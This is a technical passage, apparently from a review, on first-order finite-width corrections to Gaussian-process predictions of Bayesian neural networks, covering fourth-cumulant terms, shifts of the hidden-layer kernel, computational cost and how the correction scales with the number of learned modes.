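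- With one such derivative, integration by parts leaves a minus sign and three derivatives of $p_\Gamma$.
- With two or more, the integral is zero.

Three derivatives of $p_\Gamma$ produce a product of three $\tilde y$'s and three terms with a single $\tilde y$, which contribute equally because $U$ is symmetric. Collecting everything gives

$$\bar f(x_*)\approx\beta^{\mathsf T}y+\frac1{6N}\sum_{\mu,\nu,\rho=1}^{P}\tilde U_{*\mu\nu\rho}\Big(\tilde y_\mu\tilde y_\nu\tilde y_\rho-3\,\Gamma^{-1}_{\mu\nu}\,\tilde y_\rho\Big),$$

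$$\tilde U_{*\mu\nu\rho}=U_{*\mu\nu\rho}-\sum_{\lambda=1}^{P}\beta_\lambda\,U_{\lambda\mu\nu\rho}.$$

The same steps with $f_*^2$ in place of $f_*$ give the variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}f(x_*)\approx K(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{\mathsf T}\Gamma^{-1}k_*+\frac1{2N}\sum_{\mu,\nu=1}^{P}\tilde U_{**\mu\nu}\Big(\tilde y_\mu\tilde y_\nu-\Gamma^{-1}_{\mu\nu}\Big),$$

$$\tilde U_{**\mu\nu}=U_{**\mu\nu}-2\sum_{\rho}\beta_\rho\,U_{*\rho\mu\nu}+\sum_{\rho,\lambda}\beta_\rho\beta_\lambda\,U_{\rho\lambda\mu\nu}.$$

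Naveh and colleagues derive these formulas by integrating over whole functions, which introduces integrals over the input distribution that cancel at the end. *A self consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects* avoids those integrals by working only with the outputs at the training inputs and one test input, as above. Yaida derived the mean earlier for labels without noise.

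Conditioning a truncated series has both theoretical and experimental support. Celli bounds the error in the posterior caused by replacing the prior with its Edgeworth expansion. Naveh and colleagues trained networks with a quadratic activation on 110 examples. At large widths, adding the correction to the Gaussian-process prediction cut its squared distance from the trained networks by more than a factor of ten.

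The formulas treat $K$ as the exact covariance of the finite network's outputs. That is correct for one hidden layer. In deeper nonlinear networks the mean of the random kernel shifts by $S/N$, and this shift adds a term of the same order to the mean:

$$\frac1N\sum_\rho\Big(S_{*\rho}-\sum_\mu\beta_\mu S_{\mu\rho}\Big)\tilde y_\rho.$$

### What the terms do

Let $e_*=f(x_*)-\sum_\mu\beta_\mu f(x_\mu)$ be the error when the Gaussian-process rule predicts a random network's output at $x_*$ from that network's outputs at the training inputs. Because cumulants are linear in each argument, $\tilde U_{*\mu\nu\rho}$ is $N$ times the joint fourth cumulant of $e_*$ and three training outputs, and $\tilde U_{**\mu\nu}$ is $N$ times the joint fourth cumulant of two copies of $e_*$ and two training outputs. If the training outputs determine the test output almost perfectly, $e_*$ is small and so are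 both corrections.

The infinite-width mean is linear in the labels. The first-order correction contains one term that is linear in them and one that is cubic. A change of kernel absorbs the linear term completely. Define

$$K'(x,x')=K(x,x')-\frac1{2N}\sum_{\mu,\nu=1}^{P}\Gamma^{-1}_{\mu\nu}\,U(x,x',x_\mu,x_\nu).$$

To first order in $1/N$, ordinary Gaussian-process regression with $K'$ reproduces the linear term in the mean and the label-independent part of the variance correction. The new kernel depends on the training inputs but not on their labels, so this part of a finite network behaves like a Gaussian process that we could specify before seeing any labels.

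A kernel fixed in advance cannot produce the cubic term, because doubling every label doubles such a kernel's prediction but makes the cubic term eight times larger. Ringel and colleagues describe the cubic term as an initial form of feature learning, meaning that the hidden units adapt to the task.

The two-point example shows how the terms compete. As before, the kernel is 1 between each input and itself and 0.75 between the two training inputs, $\sigma^2=0.25$ and $k_*=(0.9,\,0.6)$. Let the network be linear with one hidden layer, for which

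$$U_{abcd}=2\,(K_{ab}K_{cd}+K_{ac}K_{bd}+K_{ad}K_{bc}).$$

Then $\beta=(0.675,\,0.075)$, and the formulas give the following, with every correction still to be divided by $N$:

| Labels | Infinite-width mean | Linear term | Cubic term | Total change in mean | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1,+1$ | 0.75 | −0.293 | +0.082 | −0.211 | −0.161 |
| $+1,-1$ | 0.60 | −0.713 | +0.600 | −0.113 | +0.263 |
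| $+2,-2$ | 1.20 | −1.425 | +4.800 | +3.375 | +2.196 |

For labels of size 1, the linear term is larger, and the correction moves the prediction towards zero. Doubling the opposite labels doubles the infinite-width prediction, but it reverses the sign of the correction and makes it thirty times as large. At $N=100$, the corrected mean in the last row is 1.234.

The infinite-width variance is about 0.35 in all three rows, but its correction is quadratic in the labels. Labels that are unlikely under the prior raise the variance, since they are evidence that the function varies more than $K$ implies, and labels that are smaller or smoother than expected lower it. If the labels are drawn from the Gaussian process plus noise, the average of $\tilde y_\mu\tilde y_\nu$ is $\Gamma^{-1}_{\mu\nu}$, so the average correction to the variance is zero.

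For a network trained by Langevin dynamics, the variance is the spread of the output during a long run. Naveh and colleagues point out that averaging many networks lowers the expected squared error by an amount equal to this variance. A correction to the variance therefore matters even when only point predictions from a single network are needed.

The correction also depends on details of the architecture that don't affect the kernel. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, while a locally connected network has separate weights at each position. Without pooling (averaging over positions before the readout), the two networks have the same infinite-width kernel, so their infinite-width predictions are also the same. Naveh and colleagues show that the networks' fourth cumulants differ, so weight sharing affects predictions starting at order $1/N$.

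Whether the correction improves accuracy depends on the task. Yaida applied the noise-free formula to a network with a quadratic activation on images of handwritten digits and found that, with few training examples, accuracy was highest at a finite width. For deep linear networks, the noise-free correction to the mean is exactly zero, and only the variance changes.

### How the hidden layer's kernel changes

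The cubic term shows that a finite network adapts, and we can see how by looking at the random kernel $\hat K$ of the last hidden layer. Training makes some fluctuations of $\hat K$ around $K$ more likely than others, so its posterior mean shifts. Zavatone-Veth, Canatar and colleagues (2021) calculated this shift in *Asymptotics of representation learning in finite Bayesian neural networks*.

Their derivation begins by integrating out the readout weights, which is exact at any width. What remains is the integral over kernel matrices from Helias and colleagues, in which the data enter through the exponent $-\tfrac12\,y^{\mathsf T}(\hat K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y-\tfrac12\log\det(\hat K+\sigma^2I)$. For a small departure of $\hat K$ from $K$, this exponent changes by $\frac12\sum_{\rho\lambda}(\tilde y_\rho\tilde y_\lambda-\Gamma^{-1}_{\rho\lambda})(\hat K_{\rho\lambda}-K_{\rho\lambda})$. Reweighting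 a distribution by a factor close to 1 shifts each average by its covariance with that factor. For a network with a single output, this gives

$$\langle\hat K_{\mu\nu}\rangle\approx\mathbb E\hat K_{\mu\nu}+\frac12\sum_{\rho,\lambda=1}^{P}\Big(\tilde y_\rho\tilde y_\lambda-\Gamma^{-1}_{\rho\lambda}\Big)\operatorname{Cov}\big(\hat K_{\mu\nu},\hat K_{\rho\lambda}\big).$$

The angle brackets denote the posterior average, while $\mathbb E$ and $\operatorname{Cov}$ are taken over the prior. With several outputs, the bracketed term becomes a sum over outputs, so a network with many outputs departs further from its infinite-width kernel.

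Zavatone-Veth and colleagues conjecture that the general result holds for any architecture with a linear readout and a well-defined Gaussian-process limit, and for any quantity computed from the hidden layers. They do not prove that the expansion is a valid asymptotic series, and they do not bound the remaining terms. The result is better supported for one hidden layer, because the prior mean of $\hat K$ is exactly $K$, its covariance is exactly of order $1/N$, and its higher cumulants are of order $1/N^2$ or smaller. For deep linear networks, the result can be derived separately by integrating directly over the layers, and the kernels of Langevin-trained linear networks on 5,000 digit images closely matched the predictions.

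For one hidden layer, the formula also describes what happens to a single unit. Let $\phi_\mu$ be the unit's activation on training example $\mu$, and define

$$A=\sum_\mu\tilde y_\mu\phi_\mu,\qquad Q=\sum_{\mu,\nu}\Gamma^{-1}_{\mu\nu}\phi_\mu\phi_\nu.$$

Training multiplies the prior probability of the unit's incoming weights by $1+(A^2-Q)/2N$, up to a constant. This factor is 1 at infinite width. At finite width, units whose activations line up with $\tilde y$, in either direction, become more common. The term $Q$ penalises units that are strongly active without improving the fit.

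This explains the cubic term in the mean. Take only the label-dependent part of the kernel's movement,

$$\Delta K_{ab}=\frac12\sum_{\rho,\lambda}\tilde y_\rho\tilde y_\lambda\operatorname{Cov}(\hat K_{ab},\hat K_{\rho\lambda}),$$

and ask how much it changes the Gaussian-process prediction. The answer is $\sum_\rho(\Delta K_{*\rho}-\sum_\mu\beta_\mu\Delta K_{\mu\rho})\,\tilde y_\rho$. The fourth cumulant is a sum of three covariances of $\hat K$, which contribute equally here, so this expression equals the cubic term exactly. (*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) uses the same link in the other direction and derives a quartic term in the outputs from the fluctuations of the hidden kernel.) The linear term in the mean has two sources. One is the label-independent part of the kernel's movement. The other is that averaging predictions over a fluctuating kernel gives a different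 answer from predicting once with the average kernel.

The label-dependent part always helps the network fit its training labels, because it changes the misfit penalty $y^{\mathsf T}(\hat K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y$ by $-\frac12\operatorname{Var}(\tilde y^{\mathsf T}\hat K\tilde y)$, which is never positive. Checking this sign reveals an error in the simplified formula that Ringel and colleagues give for deep linear networks. Their cubic term increases the prediction error because the formula omits a minus sign from an earlier line of their derivation.

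Without label noise, and with $K$ invertible, the matrix that drives the kernel becomes

$$\tilde y\tilde y^{\mathsf T}-\Gamma^{-1}=K^{-1}\big(yy^{\mathsf T}-K\big)K^{-1}.$$

It depends on the difference between the label similarities $yy^{\mathsf T}$ and the similarities $K$ that the network starts with. For a linear network with one hidden layer, the covariance of $\hat K$ cancels the two factors of $K^{-1}$ and leaves

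$$\langle\hat K\rangle\approx K+\frac1N\big(yy^{\mathsf T}-K\big).$$

The average kernel moves a fraction $1/N$ of the way from the input similarities to the label similarities. For the two training inputs with similarity 0.75 and $N=100$, the similarity rises to 0.7525 if both labels are $+1$ and falls to 0.7325 if the labels are $+1$ and $-1$. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues recovered this formula as a limiting case of results that Aitchison, and Li and Sompolinsky, had reached by other methods.

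Nonlinear networks can behave in much the same way. Suppose that the training inputs are mutually perpendicular and the activation is an odd function such as tanh. The infinite-width kernel between any two different inputs is then zero. If $v$ is the kernel between an input and itself, the correction gives

$$\langle\hat K_{\mu\nu}\rangle\approx\frac1N\Big(\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}\Big)^2y_\mu y_\nu\qquad(\mu\neq\nu),$$

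which tends to $y_\mu y_\nu/N$ as the noise vanishes. Each similarity depends only on the labels of the two inputs concerned. ReLU activations have a positive mean, which gives all inputs something in common, and then every entry of the correction depends on every label. For general inputs, the covariance of $\hat K$ mixes the entries further, so the kernel need not move in a straight line towards $yy^{\mathsf T}$.

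Strong label noise weakens the effect. For large $\sigma^2$, the driving matrix is approximately $-I/\sigma^2+(yy^{\mathsf T}+K)/\sigma^4$. The labels enter only at second order in $1/\sigma^2$, where their similarities $yy^{\mathsf T}$ are added to the kernel $K$ instead of being offset by it.

### The procedure and its cost

To compute the corrected mean at a test input:

1. Compute the kernel $K$ on the training inputs and the vector $k_*$, and form $\Gamma=K+\sigma^2I$.
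2. Solve $\Gamma\tilde y=y$ and $\Gamma\beta=k_*$, and compute the matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$.
3. Compute the fourth cumulant $U$ for every set of four training inputs, and for the test input with every set of three.
4. Evaluate the following sum at each training input and at the test input:
$$b(x)=\frac16\sum_{\mu,\nu,\rho}U(x,x_\mu,x_\nu,x_\rho)\big(\tilde y_\mu\tilde y_\nu\tilde y_\rho-3\Gamma^{-1}_{\mu\nu}\tilde y_\rho\big).$$
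5. Add $\frac1N\big(b(x_*)-\sum_\lambda\beta_\lambda b(x_\lambda)\big)$ to the Gaussian-process mean.

The values of $b$ at the training inputs do not depend on the test input, so they can be computed once and reused for every prediction. Computing the variance requires the same arrays, plus the entries of $U$ in which the test input appears twice.

Step 3 takes the most computation and memory. The kernel has $P^2$ entries and solving the linear systems takes about $P^3$ operations, but the fourth cumulant has $P^4$ entries. Naveh and colleagues used 110 examples, which gives about 150 million entries, or 1.2 gigabytes in double precision. For 1,000 examples, the kernel takes 8 megabytes and the fourth cumulant takes 8 terabytes. Since $U$ does not depend on the order of its four inputs, storing each set of inputs once reduces the memory by a factor of about 24, but doubling $P$ multiplies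 it by 16, which cancels most of that reduction.

For one hidden layer, each entry requires the average $\mathbb E[\phi_\mu\phi_\nu\phi_\rho\phi_\lambda]$, a Gaussian integral in up to four dimensions. For polynomial activations, this integral reduces to products of input overlaps, and Naveh and colleagues give the full expression for $\phi(z)=z^2$. For ReLU and the error function, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues note that it has no closed form for general inputs.

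Naveh and colleagues instead expand the ReLU average in powers of the overlaps between inputs. Random inputs in $d$ dimensions overlap by only about $1/\sqrt d$, so for large $d$ the series should converge when all four inputs are different, but it can diverge when an input repeats. They suggest leaving out the entries with a repeated input when $P$ is large, because these are relatively few (about 5% at $P=110$). But when inputs are nearly perpendicular, many of these entries are of order 1 while the entries for four different inputs are close to zero, so the omitted entries can matter even though they are few. Computing them by direct integration is safer, and the integral has at most three dimensions because an input repeats.

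With one hidden layer, it is also possible to skip the array altogether. All the sums over $U$ reduce to averages over a single random hidden unit, with $A$ and $Q$ as above and $\epsilon=\phi(w\cdot x_*)-\sum_\mu\beta_\mu\phi_\mu$. Substituting the fourth cumulant of a one-hidden-layer network into the corrected mean gives

$$\bar f_1(x_*)=\frac12\mathbb E\big[\epsilon A^3-3\,\epsilon AQ\big]-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,(\beta^{\mathsf T}\tilde y)\big(\tilde y^{\mathsf T}K\tilde y-\operatorname{tr}\Gamma^{-1}K\big)+\sigma^2\beta^{\mathsf T}\Gamma^{-1}K\tilde y,$$

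where $\bar f_1$ is the coefficient of $1/N$. Only the first average requires sampling. Draw $M$ random hidden units, evaluate each on all the inputs, and average. This takes about $MP^2$ operations and no more memory than the kernel, and it works for any activation function. The products in the average can fluctuate strongly from unit to unit, so $M$ has to be large enough for the estimate to settle. In the two-point example the formula returns −0.1125 for labels $+1$ and $-1$, in agreement with the table.

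Deeper nonlinear networks cannot be reduced to one unit in this way, because the units in later layers share the same random inputs. Their fourth cumulant must be computed with the layer-by-layer recursion. In convolutional networks, each index must also specify a position within the image. Even for linear convolutional networks, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found the general calculation impractical and computed the predicted kernels only for readouts that simplify the sums over positions.

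In all of these formulas, each repeated index is a sum over the training set, including the sums inside $A$ and $Q$.

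## Estimating the size of the correction from the data

Computing the full first-order correction requires the fourth cumulant at every set of four training inputs, which is infeasible for most datasets. Estimating the correction's size requires only the kernel matrix, the labels and about $P^3$ operations, the same as an ordinary infinite-width prediction. The estimate also shows how the correction depends on the amount of data, which is not explicit in the formulas so far. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues say that dataset size appears only implicitly in their result.

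### Why the data enter as a sum

Let $O$ be any quantity that depends on the hidden layer but not on the readout weights, such as an entry of the random kernel $\hat K$. Let $\ell$ be the log-likelihood, here the logarithm of the probability of the labels given the hidden layer, averaged over the readout weights. By Bayes' rule, the posterior average of $O$ is

$$\langle O\rangle=\frac{\mathbb E\big[O\,e^{\ell}\big]}{\mathbb E\big[e^{\ell}\big]},$$

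where $\mathbb E$ is the average over the prior. Now switch the data on gradually, by replacing $e^{\ell}$ with $e^{t\ell}$ and raising $t$ from 0 to 1. Differentiating the ratio gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle O\rangle_t=\operatorname{Cov}_t(O,\ell).$$

At $t=0$ this is the covariance under the prior. If it changes little on the way to $t=1$, then

$$\langle O\rangle\approx\mathbb E\,O+\operatorname{Cov}(O,\ell).$$

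To first order, training shifts any kernel quantity by its prior covariance with the log-likelihood $\ell$. Expanding $\ell$ to first order in $\hat K-K$ gives the formula for the movement of the hidden kernel as a special case.

The width and the dataset affect this covariance in different ways. With one hidden layer, the entries of $\hat K$ are averages over $N$ independent units, so the covariance between any two of them is of order $1/N$. The log-likelihood, on the other hand, is a sum over examples. The labels are correlated with each other, but the chain rule of probability still splits $\ell$ into $P$ terms:

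$$\ell=\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\log p\big(y_\mu\mid y_1,\dots,y_{\mu-1}\big).$$

The size of the shift depends on the labels. If a small change in the kernel makes most of them more probable, the gains add up, so $\ell$ changes in proportion to $P$ and the shift is of order $P/N$. If the change makes some labels more probable and others less, the terms largely cancel and the shift is much smaller.

### A network whose kernel has a random scale

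The linear network with one hidden layer shows this explicitly, because only the scale of its kernel is random. Its random function is a Gaussian random function multiplied by the length $|a|$ of the readout vector, so the finite network is exactly an infinite one with kernel $sK$, where $s=|a|^2$. Here $Ns$ is a sum of $N$ squared standard Gaussians (a chi-squared variable with $N$ degrees of freedom), so $s$ has mean 1 and variance $2/N$. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (2024) gives the general version, which has one independent random factor per hidden layer. For a network with $D$ outputs, each factor is a random $D\times D$ matrix.

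Freezing the hidden weights instead gives the random kernel $\hat K$ of the earlier sections, so the same network now has two descriptions. They agree because of a property of Gaussian samples that Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) use throughout their theory in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*. For a linear network and any fixed vector $v$, the ratio $v^{\mathsf T}\hat Kv/v^{\mathsf T}Kv$ is distributed exactly like $s$. The two random kernels therefore have the same distribution along any single direction, which is enough to give the outputs the same distribution. They are still different objects, since $\hat K$ describes what the hidden units represent and $sK$ is an effective kernel that yields the right predictions.

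For a given scale, the log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$\ell(s)=-\tfrac12\,y^{\mathsf T}(sK+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y-\tfrac12\log\det(sK+\sigma^2I).$$

Near $s=1$ its covariance with $s$ is the variance $2/N$ times the slope $\ell'(1)$. Differentiating gives

$$\langle s\rangle-1\approx\frac1N\Big[\,y^{\mathsf T}\Gamma^{-1}K\Gamma^{-1}y-\operatorname{tr}\big(K\Gamma^{-1}\big)\Big].$$

The first term grows when the labels are larger or rougher than the kernel implies. The second is the cost of spreading probability over a wider range of functions. Without noise, $\Gamma=K$ and the formula becomes

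$$\langle s\rangle-1\approx\frac PN\,(r-1),\qquad r=\frac{y^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}y}{P}.$$

The load $P/N$ appears here multiplied by a factor that depends on the labels. The quantity $r$ is the target-to-prior ratio.

We can check the formula on the two-point example. For labels $+1$ and $-1$, it gives a shift of $0.625/N$ in the mean of $s$. The infinite-width prediction with kernel $sK$ is $1.2\,s/(1+s)$, which has slope $0.3$ and second derivative $-0.3$ at $s=1$. Averaging over $s$ changes the prediction by $0.3\times0.625/N$ because the mean shifts, and by $-0.3/N$ because $s$ fluctuates. The total is $-0.1125/N$, which matches the result from the fourth cumulant.

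Helias and colleagues derive the shift differently, by finding the most probable value of $s$. The prior density of $s$ falls off as $\exp[-\frac N2(s-1-\log s)]$. Setting the slope of the total exponent to zero and expanding around $s=1$ gives the formula above. The condition printed in their notes is missing a factor of $\frac12$ in front of the trace. Without that factor, the shift for noise-free labels with $r=1$ comes out as $-P/N$, when the correct first-order shift is zero.

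A shift can be small and still lie far outside the range that the prior makes likely. With $N=10{,}000$, $P=500$ and $r=4$, the noise-free formula gives a shift of 0.15, while the standard deviation of $s$ under the prior is only 0.014. This does not invalidate the estimate. Reweighting a Gaussian variable by the exponential of a linear function moves its mean by exactly the covariance, however many standard deviations that is. The error comes mostly from the curvature of $\ell(s)$, which competes with the prior's curvature of $N/2$, and its relative size is of order $rP/N$. The estimate is therefore reliable when it is small, and a large value shows that the first-order theory has failed without giving the true shift. (For this network one can also compute the posterior of $s$ exactly.)

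For other activation functions, the random kernel changes shape as well as scale, so no single number describes the change exactly. But the term that involves the labels depends only on how much $\tilde y^{\mathsf T}\hat K\tilde y$ fluctuates, where $\tilde y=\Gamma^{-1}y$ as before. This quadratic form is the average of $A^2$ over hidden units, with $A=\sum_\mu\tilde y_\mu\phi_\mu$. If many examples contribute to $A$, it is often close to Gaussian across random units, and the relative variance of the quadratic form is then $2/N$, as in the linear network. Baglioni and colleagues report that earlier work on single-output networks with one hidden layer and general activations found the same overall rescaling at fixed load. That work relied on a similar Gaussian approximation, which it justified only informally. With several outputs or convolutional layers, the effective kernel also changes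 shape.

### Typical labels and surprising ones

Without noise, the ratio $r$ has a simple meaning. Show the infinite-width network the training examples one at a time. Let $e_\mu$ be its error in predicting label $\mu$ from the earlier labels, and $v_\mu$ the variance it gave that prediction. The chain rule then turns the quadratic form into a sum:

$$y^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}y=\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\frac{e_\mu^2}{v_\mu}.$$

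So $r$ is the average squared error in units of the predicted variance. In the two-point example without noise, the first label contributes 1. The network then predicts 0.75 for the second label, with variance 0.4375. If that label is $+1$, it contributes 0.14 and $r=0.57$. If it is $-1$, it contributes 7 and $r=4$.

For labels that are a typical draw from the prior, each term in the sum averages 1, so the sum is close to $P$ and nearly cancels the trace. The sum fluctuates with standard deviation $\sqrt{2P}$, which leaves a shift of about $\sqrt{2P}/N$ in either direction, or 0.045 at $P=N=1000$. Labels twice as large have $r$ close to 4, and the formula then gives a shift of 3 for the same $P$ and $N$. The same network with the same inputs can therefore be very close to the infinite-width limit or far from it, depending on the labels.

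The cancellation is a general fact about likelihoods: the slope of a log-likelihood averages to zero when the data come from the model at which one takes the slope. It therefore survives label noise, as it did in the correction to the variance. If instead the target has $r$ times the variance that the prior expects, so that the average of $yy^{\mathsf T}$ is $rK+\sigma^2I$, the average shift is

$$\langle s\rangle-1\approx\frac{r-1}{N}\operatorname{tr}\Big[\big(K\Gamma^{-1}\big)^2\Big].$$

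Real labels have no reason to be typical. Sometimes the mismatch is only one of units: a programmer codes two classes as $\pm1$ while the prior variance of the output is 0.1. Multiplying the readout variance by $r$ removes this kind of mismatch, and in the linear network it removes the leading shift as well. Other mismatches are harder to remove. If two training images are nearly identical, with kernel 0.99 between them, and one is mislabelled, this pair alone has $r=100$. Assuming some label noise limits the damage. Each eigenvalue $\kappa$ of the matrix $K$ contributes to the label term through the factor $\kappa/(\kappa+\sigma^2)^2$, which is never larger than $1/4\sigma^2$. The first-order shift therefore always lies between

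$$-\frac1N\operatorname{tr}(K\Gamma^{-1})\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|y|^2}{4\sigma^2N}.$$

For labels of $\pm1$, the upper limit is $P/(4\sigma^2N)$.

### Where a factor of $P^2$ comes from

Ringel and colleagues arrive at a more pessimistic count. They average over random datasets and examine the part of the correction that is cubic in the labels. For the mean prediction it has the form

$$\frac{P^2}{N\sigma^4}\times(\text{a product of three infinite-width errors}),$$

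with integrals over the inputs that weight the errors by the kernel. The factor $P^2$ counts pairs of examples. The label term $\tilde y^{\mathsf T}K\tilde y$ is a sum over all $P^2$ pairs, and each $\tilde y_\mu$ is a residual divided by $\sigma^2$.

Whether the correction is small then depends on how fast the errors shrink as the dataset grows. If the squared error of the infinite-width network falls as $P^{-\delta}$, each error falls as $P^{-\delta/2}$, so the correction scales as $P^{2-3\delta/2}/N$. At fixed width it stays small for large datasets only if $\delta>4/3$. Ringel and colleagues compare this with exponents from Bahri and colleagues' study of neural scaling laws, which are about 1 when the random choice of data limits the accuracy, and between 0.26 and 0.58 when the accuracy is limited by how finely the data cover the space of inputs. All of these are below $4/3$, so the expansion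 eventually stops being valid as the dataset grows at fixed width. If the number of parameters of a deep network grows in proportion to $P$, its width grows as $\sqrt P$, and the correction stays constant for $\delta=1$ but still grows for any smaller exponent.

They conclude that the series converges poorly unless $P\ll N$. Few practical networks meet that condition, since typical widths are about 1,000 units in fully connected networks and 100 channels in convolutional ones. Baglioni and colleagues also note that realistic networks are large but usually not wide compared with the number of training examples.

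The conclusion is sound as a warning, but the count of $P^2$ overstates the growth because it treats the kernel-weighted errors as if they were as large as the errors themselves. The label term can't exceed the upper limit above, $|y|^2/4\sigma^2$, which grows only as $P$. The growth is slower because, when the kernel between many pairs of examples is large, the network learns the component of the target that those examples share, and the residuals along it shrink. The residuals stay large only along components to which the kernel gives little weight.

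To make this quantitative, decompose the kernel into eigenfunctions with respect to the distribution of inputs. Let $\lambda_k$ be the eigenvalues and $y_k$ the coefficients of the target. For a large dataset, the leading eigenvalues of the matrix $K$ are close to $P\lambda_k$. Substituting these values gives the equivalent-kernel approximation, in which the infinite-width network learns a fraction

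$$g_k=\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\sigma^2/P}$$

of component $k$. A component with $\lambda_k\gg\sigma^2/P$ is a learned mode, with $g_k$ near 1. One with $\lambda_k\ll\sigma^2/P$ is still unlearned. The two terms in the kernel shift become

$$y^{\mathsf T}\Gamma^{-1}K\Gamma^{-1}y\approx\sum_k\frac{y_k^2\,\lambda_k}{(\lambda_k+\sigma^2/P)^2},\qquad \operatorname{tr}(K\Gamma^{-1})\approx\sum_kg_k.$$

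The first sum also appears in the simplified formula that Ringel and colleagues give for linear networks. They find that the finite width multiplies the infinite-width error by

$$1+\frac{u_1}{2N}\sum_k\frac{y_k^2\,\lambda_k}{(\lambda_k+\sigma^2/P)^2},$$

where $u_1$ measures the fourth cumulant and equals 2 for a linear network with one hidden layer. The random-scale representation gives an independent value. With kernel $sK$, the error in component $k$ is proportional to $1/(s\lambda_k+\sigma^2/P)$, so a small change in $s$ multiplies it by

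$$1-g_k\big(\langle s\rangle-1\big),$$

apart from a term of at most $2/N$ due to the fluctuations of $s$. The size of the label term agrees, including the constant. The sign should be negative, because of the minus sign lost in their derivation. Their formula also lacks the factor $g_k$. This makes little difference for learned modes, but for a component of which the network has learned a tenth, it makes the effect ten times too large. Finally, it leaves out the trace, since Ringel and colleagues deliberately consider only the cubic term. For labels typical of the prior, the trace is what cancels most of the shift, so the cubic term alone cannot show that such a network is close to its limit.

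### Learned modes over width

The sums over $k$ suggest that the number of learned modes relative to the width is a better measure of the correction's size than the load. Each learned mode contributes about $y_k^2/\lambda_k-1$ to the bracket, while modes far beyond the learned ones contribute almost nothing. The number of learned modes can be much smaller than the number of examples.

Take the simplest spectrum, a linear network on random inputs in $d$ dimensions. The kernel has $d$ equal eigenvalues of $1/d$. Let the assumed noise level be 1 and let the target have total power $\sum_ky_k^2=4$, four times what the prior expects. The labels are exact values of the target, without added noise. At $d=N=1000$ the first-order shift is:

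| Examples $P$ | Load $P/N$ | Shift, equivalent kernel | Shift, actual random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | −0.06 | +0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 2.93 | 2.93 |

From the second row to the third, the load rises by a factor of 100 and the shift by a factor of about six. The shift levels off at $(4-1)\,d/N=3$ because there are only 1,000 modes to learn, and further examples add nothing once the network has learned them all. This is far too large for first-order theory, so the last row shows only that the infinite-width kernel is badly wrong.

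The equivalent kernel gives the wrong sign in the first row. Ringel and colleagues note that the approximation requires the squared error to be much smaller than the noise level, but with 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the network has hardly learned anything, and the squared error is more than three times the noise level. The correct sign follows from a direct estimate. The inputs are nearly perpendicular, so $K\approx I$ and $\Gamma\approx2I$. The label term is then about $400/4=100$ and the trace about $100/2=50$, which gives a shift of $+0.05$.

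A more accurate version of the approximation treats the unlearned part of the function as additional noise. It replaces $\sigma^2$ in $g_k$ by an effective noise level that solves

$$\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2=\sigma^2+\sum_k\Big(\frac{P}{\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2}+\frac1{\lambda_k}\Big)^{-1}.$$

Ringel and colleagues derive this equation for high-dimensional inputs. In the example, it gives effective noise levels of 1.95, 1.62 and 1.01. The corresponding traces are 49, 382 and 990. Differentiating the trace with respect to $\sigma^2$ gives the label term. The last column of the table comes from this calculation. With an actual dataset, these steps are unnecessary because one can evaluate the original formula directly on the matrix $K$.

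Natural data rarely have equal eigenvalues. A common model is a power law, $\lambda_k=k^{-1-a}$ with $a>0$, and a target whose power follows the same law, $y_k^2=r\,k^{-1-a}$. With $\sigma^2=1$, mode $k$ is learned once $P\lambda_k>1$, so the number of learned modes is about

$$k_T=P^{1/(1+a)}.$$

Split the label term at $k_T$. Each learned mode contributes about $y_k^2/\lambda_k=r$, for a total of $r\,k_T$. Each unlearned mode contributes about $P^2y_k^2\lambda_k=rP^2k^{-2-2a}$. Summing these from $k_T$ onwards gives

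$$\frac{rP^2}{1+2a}\,k_T^{-1-2a}=\frac{r}{1+2a}\,k_T.$$

Both parts grow as $k_T$, as does the trace. The shift is therefore of order

$$\frac{k_T}{N}=\frac{P^{1/(1+a)}}{N},$$

the number of learned modes divided by the width. Ringel and colleagues obtain the same power from the unlearned modes, which they describe as dominant. In fact the learned modes contribute the larger share.

If the labels also contain the assumed noise, the average shift is $(r-1)/N$ times $\sum_kg_k^2$. For $a=1$ this sum is close to $\frac\pi4k_T$. With 10,000 examples, $k_T=100$ and the sum is about 78. A network with 1,000 units and $r=4$ then has a shift of about 0.23, even though it has ten training examples per unit. With a million examples, the same network has a shift of about 2.4. The two rules differ by a factor of 100 at 10,000 examples and by a factor of 1,000 at a million.

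The exponent depends on the target as well as the kernel. If the target is rougher than a typical function drawn from the kernel's prior, with $y_k^2\propto k^{-1-b}$ and $0<b<a$, the same split gives a label term of order $P^{(1+a-b)/(1+a)}$, which approaches $P$ as $b$ goes to zero. Lowering the assumed noise also raises the number of learned modes, since mode $k$ is learned when $P\lambda_k>\sigma^2$. In the limit of zero noise with $K$ invertible, the network fits every label exactly, $\operatorname{tr}[(K\Gamma^{-1})^2]$ equals $P$, and the estimate returns to $(P/N)(r-1)$. The plain load is therefore the right measure for a network that interpolates its training data.

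This may partly explain why first-order theory works on some datasets that look too large for it. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues used the theory to match the kernels of linear networks trained on 5,000 digit images. Those images have at most $28\times28=784$ pixels, so a linear network has at most 784 modes to learn from them, and many of the pixels hardly vary.

### Why the mean prediction can hide the shift

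Naveh and colleagues evaluated the first-order correction to the mean prediction for a quadratic target with $d(d+1)/2$ coefficients to learn, on a $d$-dimensional sphere. The correction at first grew linearly with the dataset size $P$, then reached a maximum and fell as $1/P$, along with the error of the infinite-width network. This decline seems to conflict with the fact that the kernel shift never decreases with more data.

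The two results concern different quantities. With kernel $sK$, the network learns a fraction $s\lambda_k/(s\lambda_k+\sigma^2/P)$ of component $k$. Differentiating this at $s=1$ shows that the kernel shift changes the prediction by

$$g_k(1-g_k)\,\big(\langle s\rangle-1\big)\,y_k.$$

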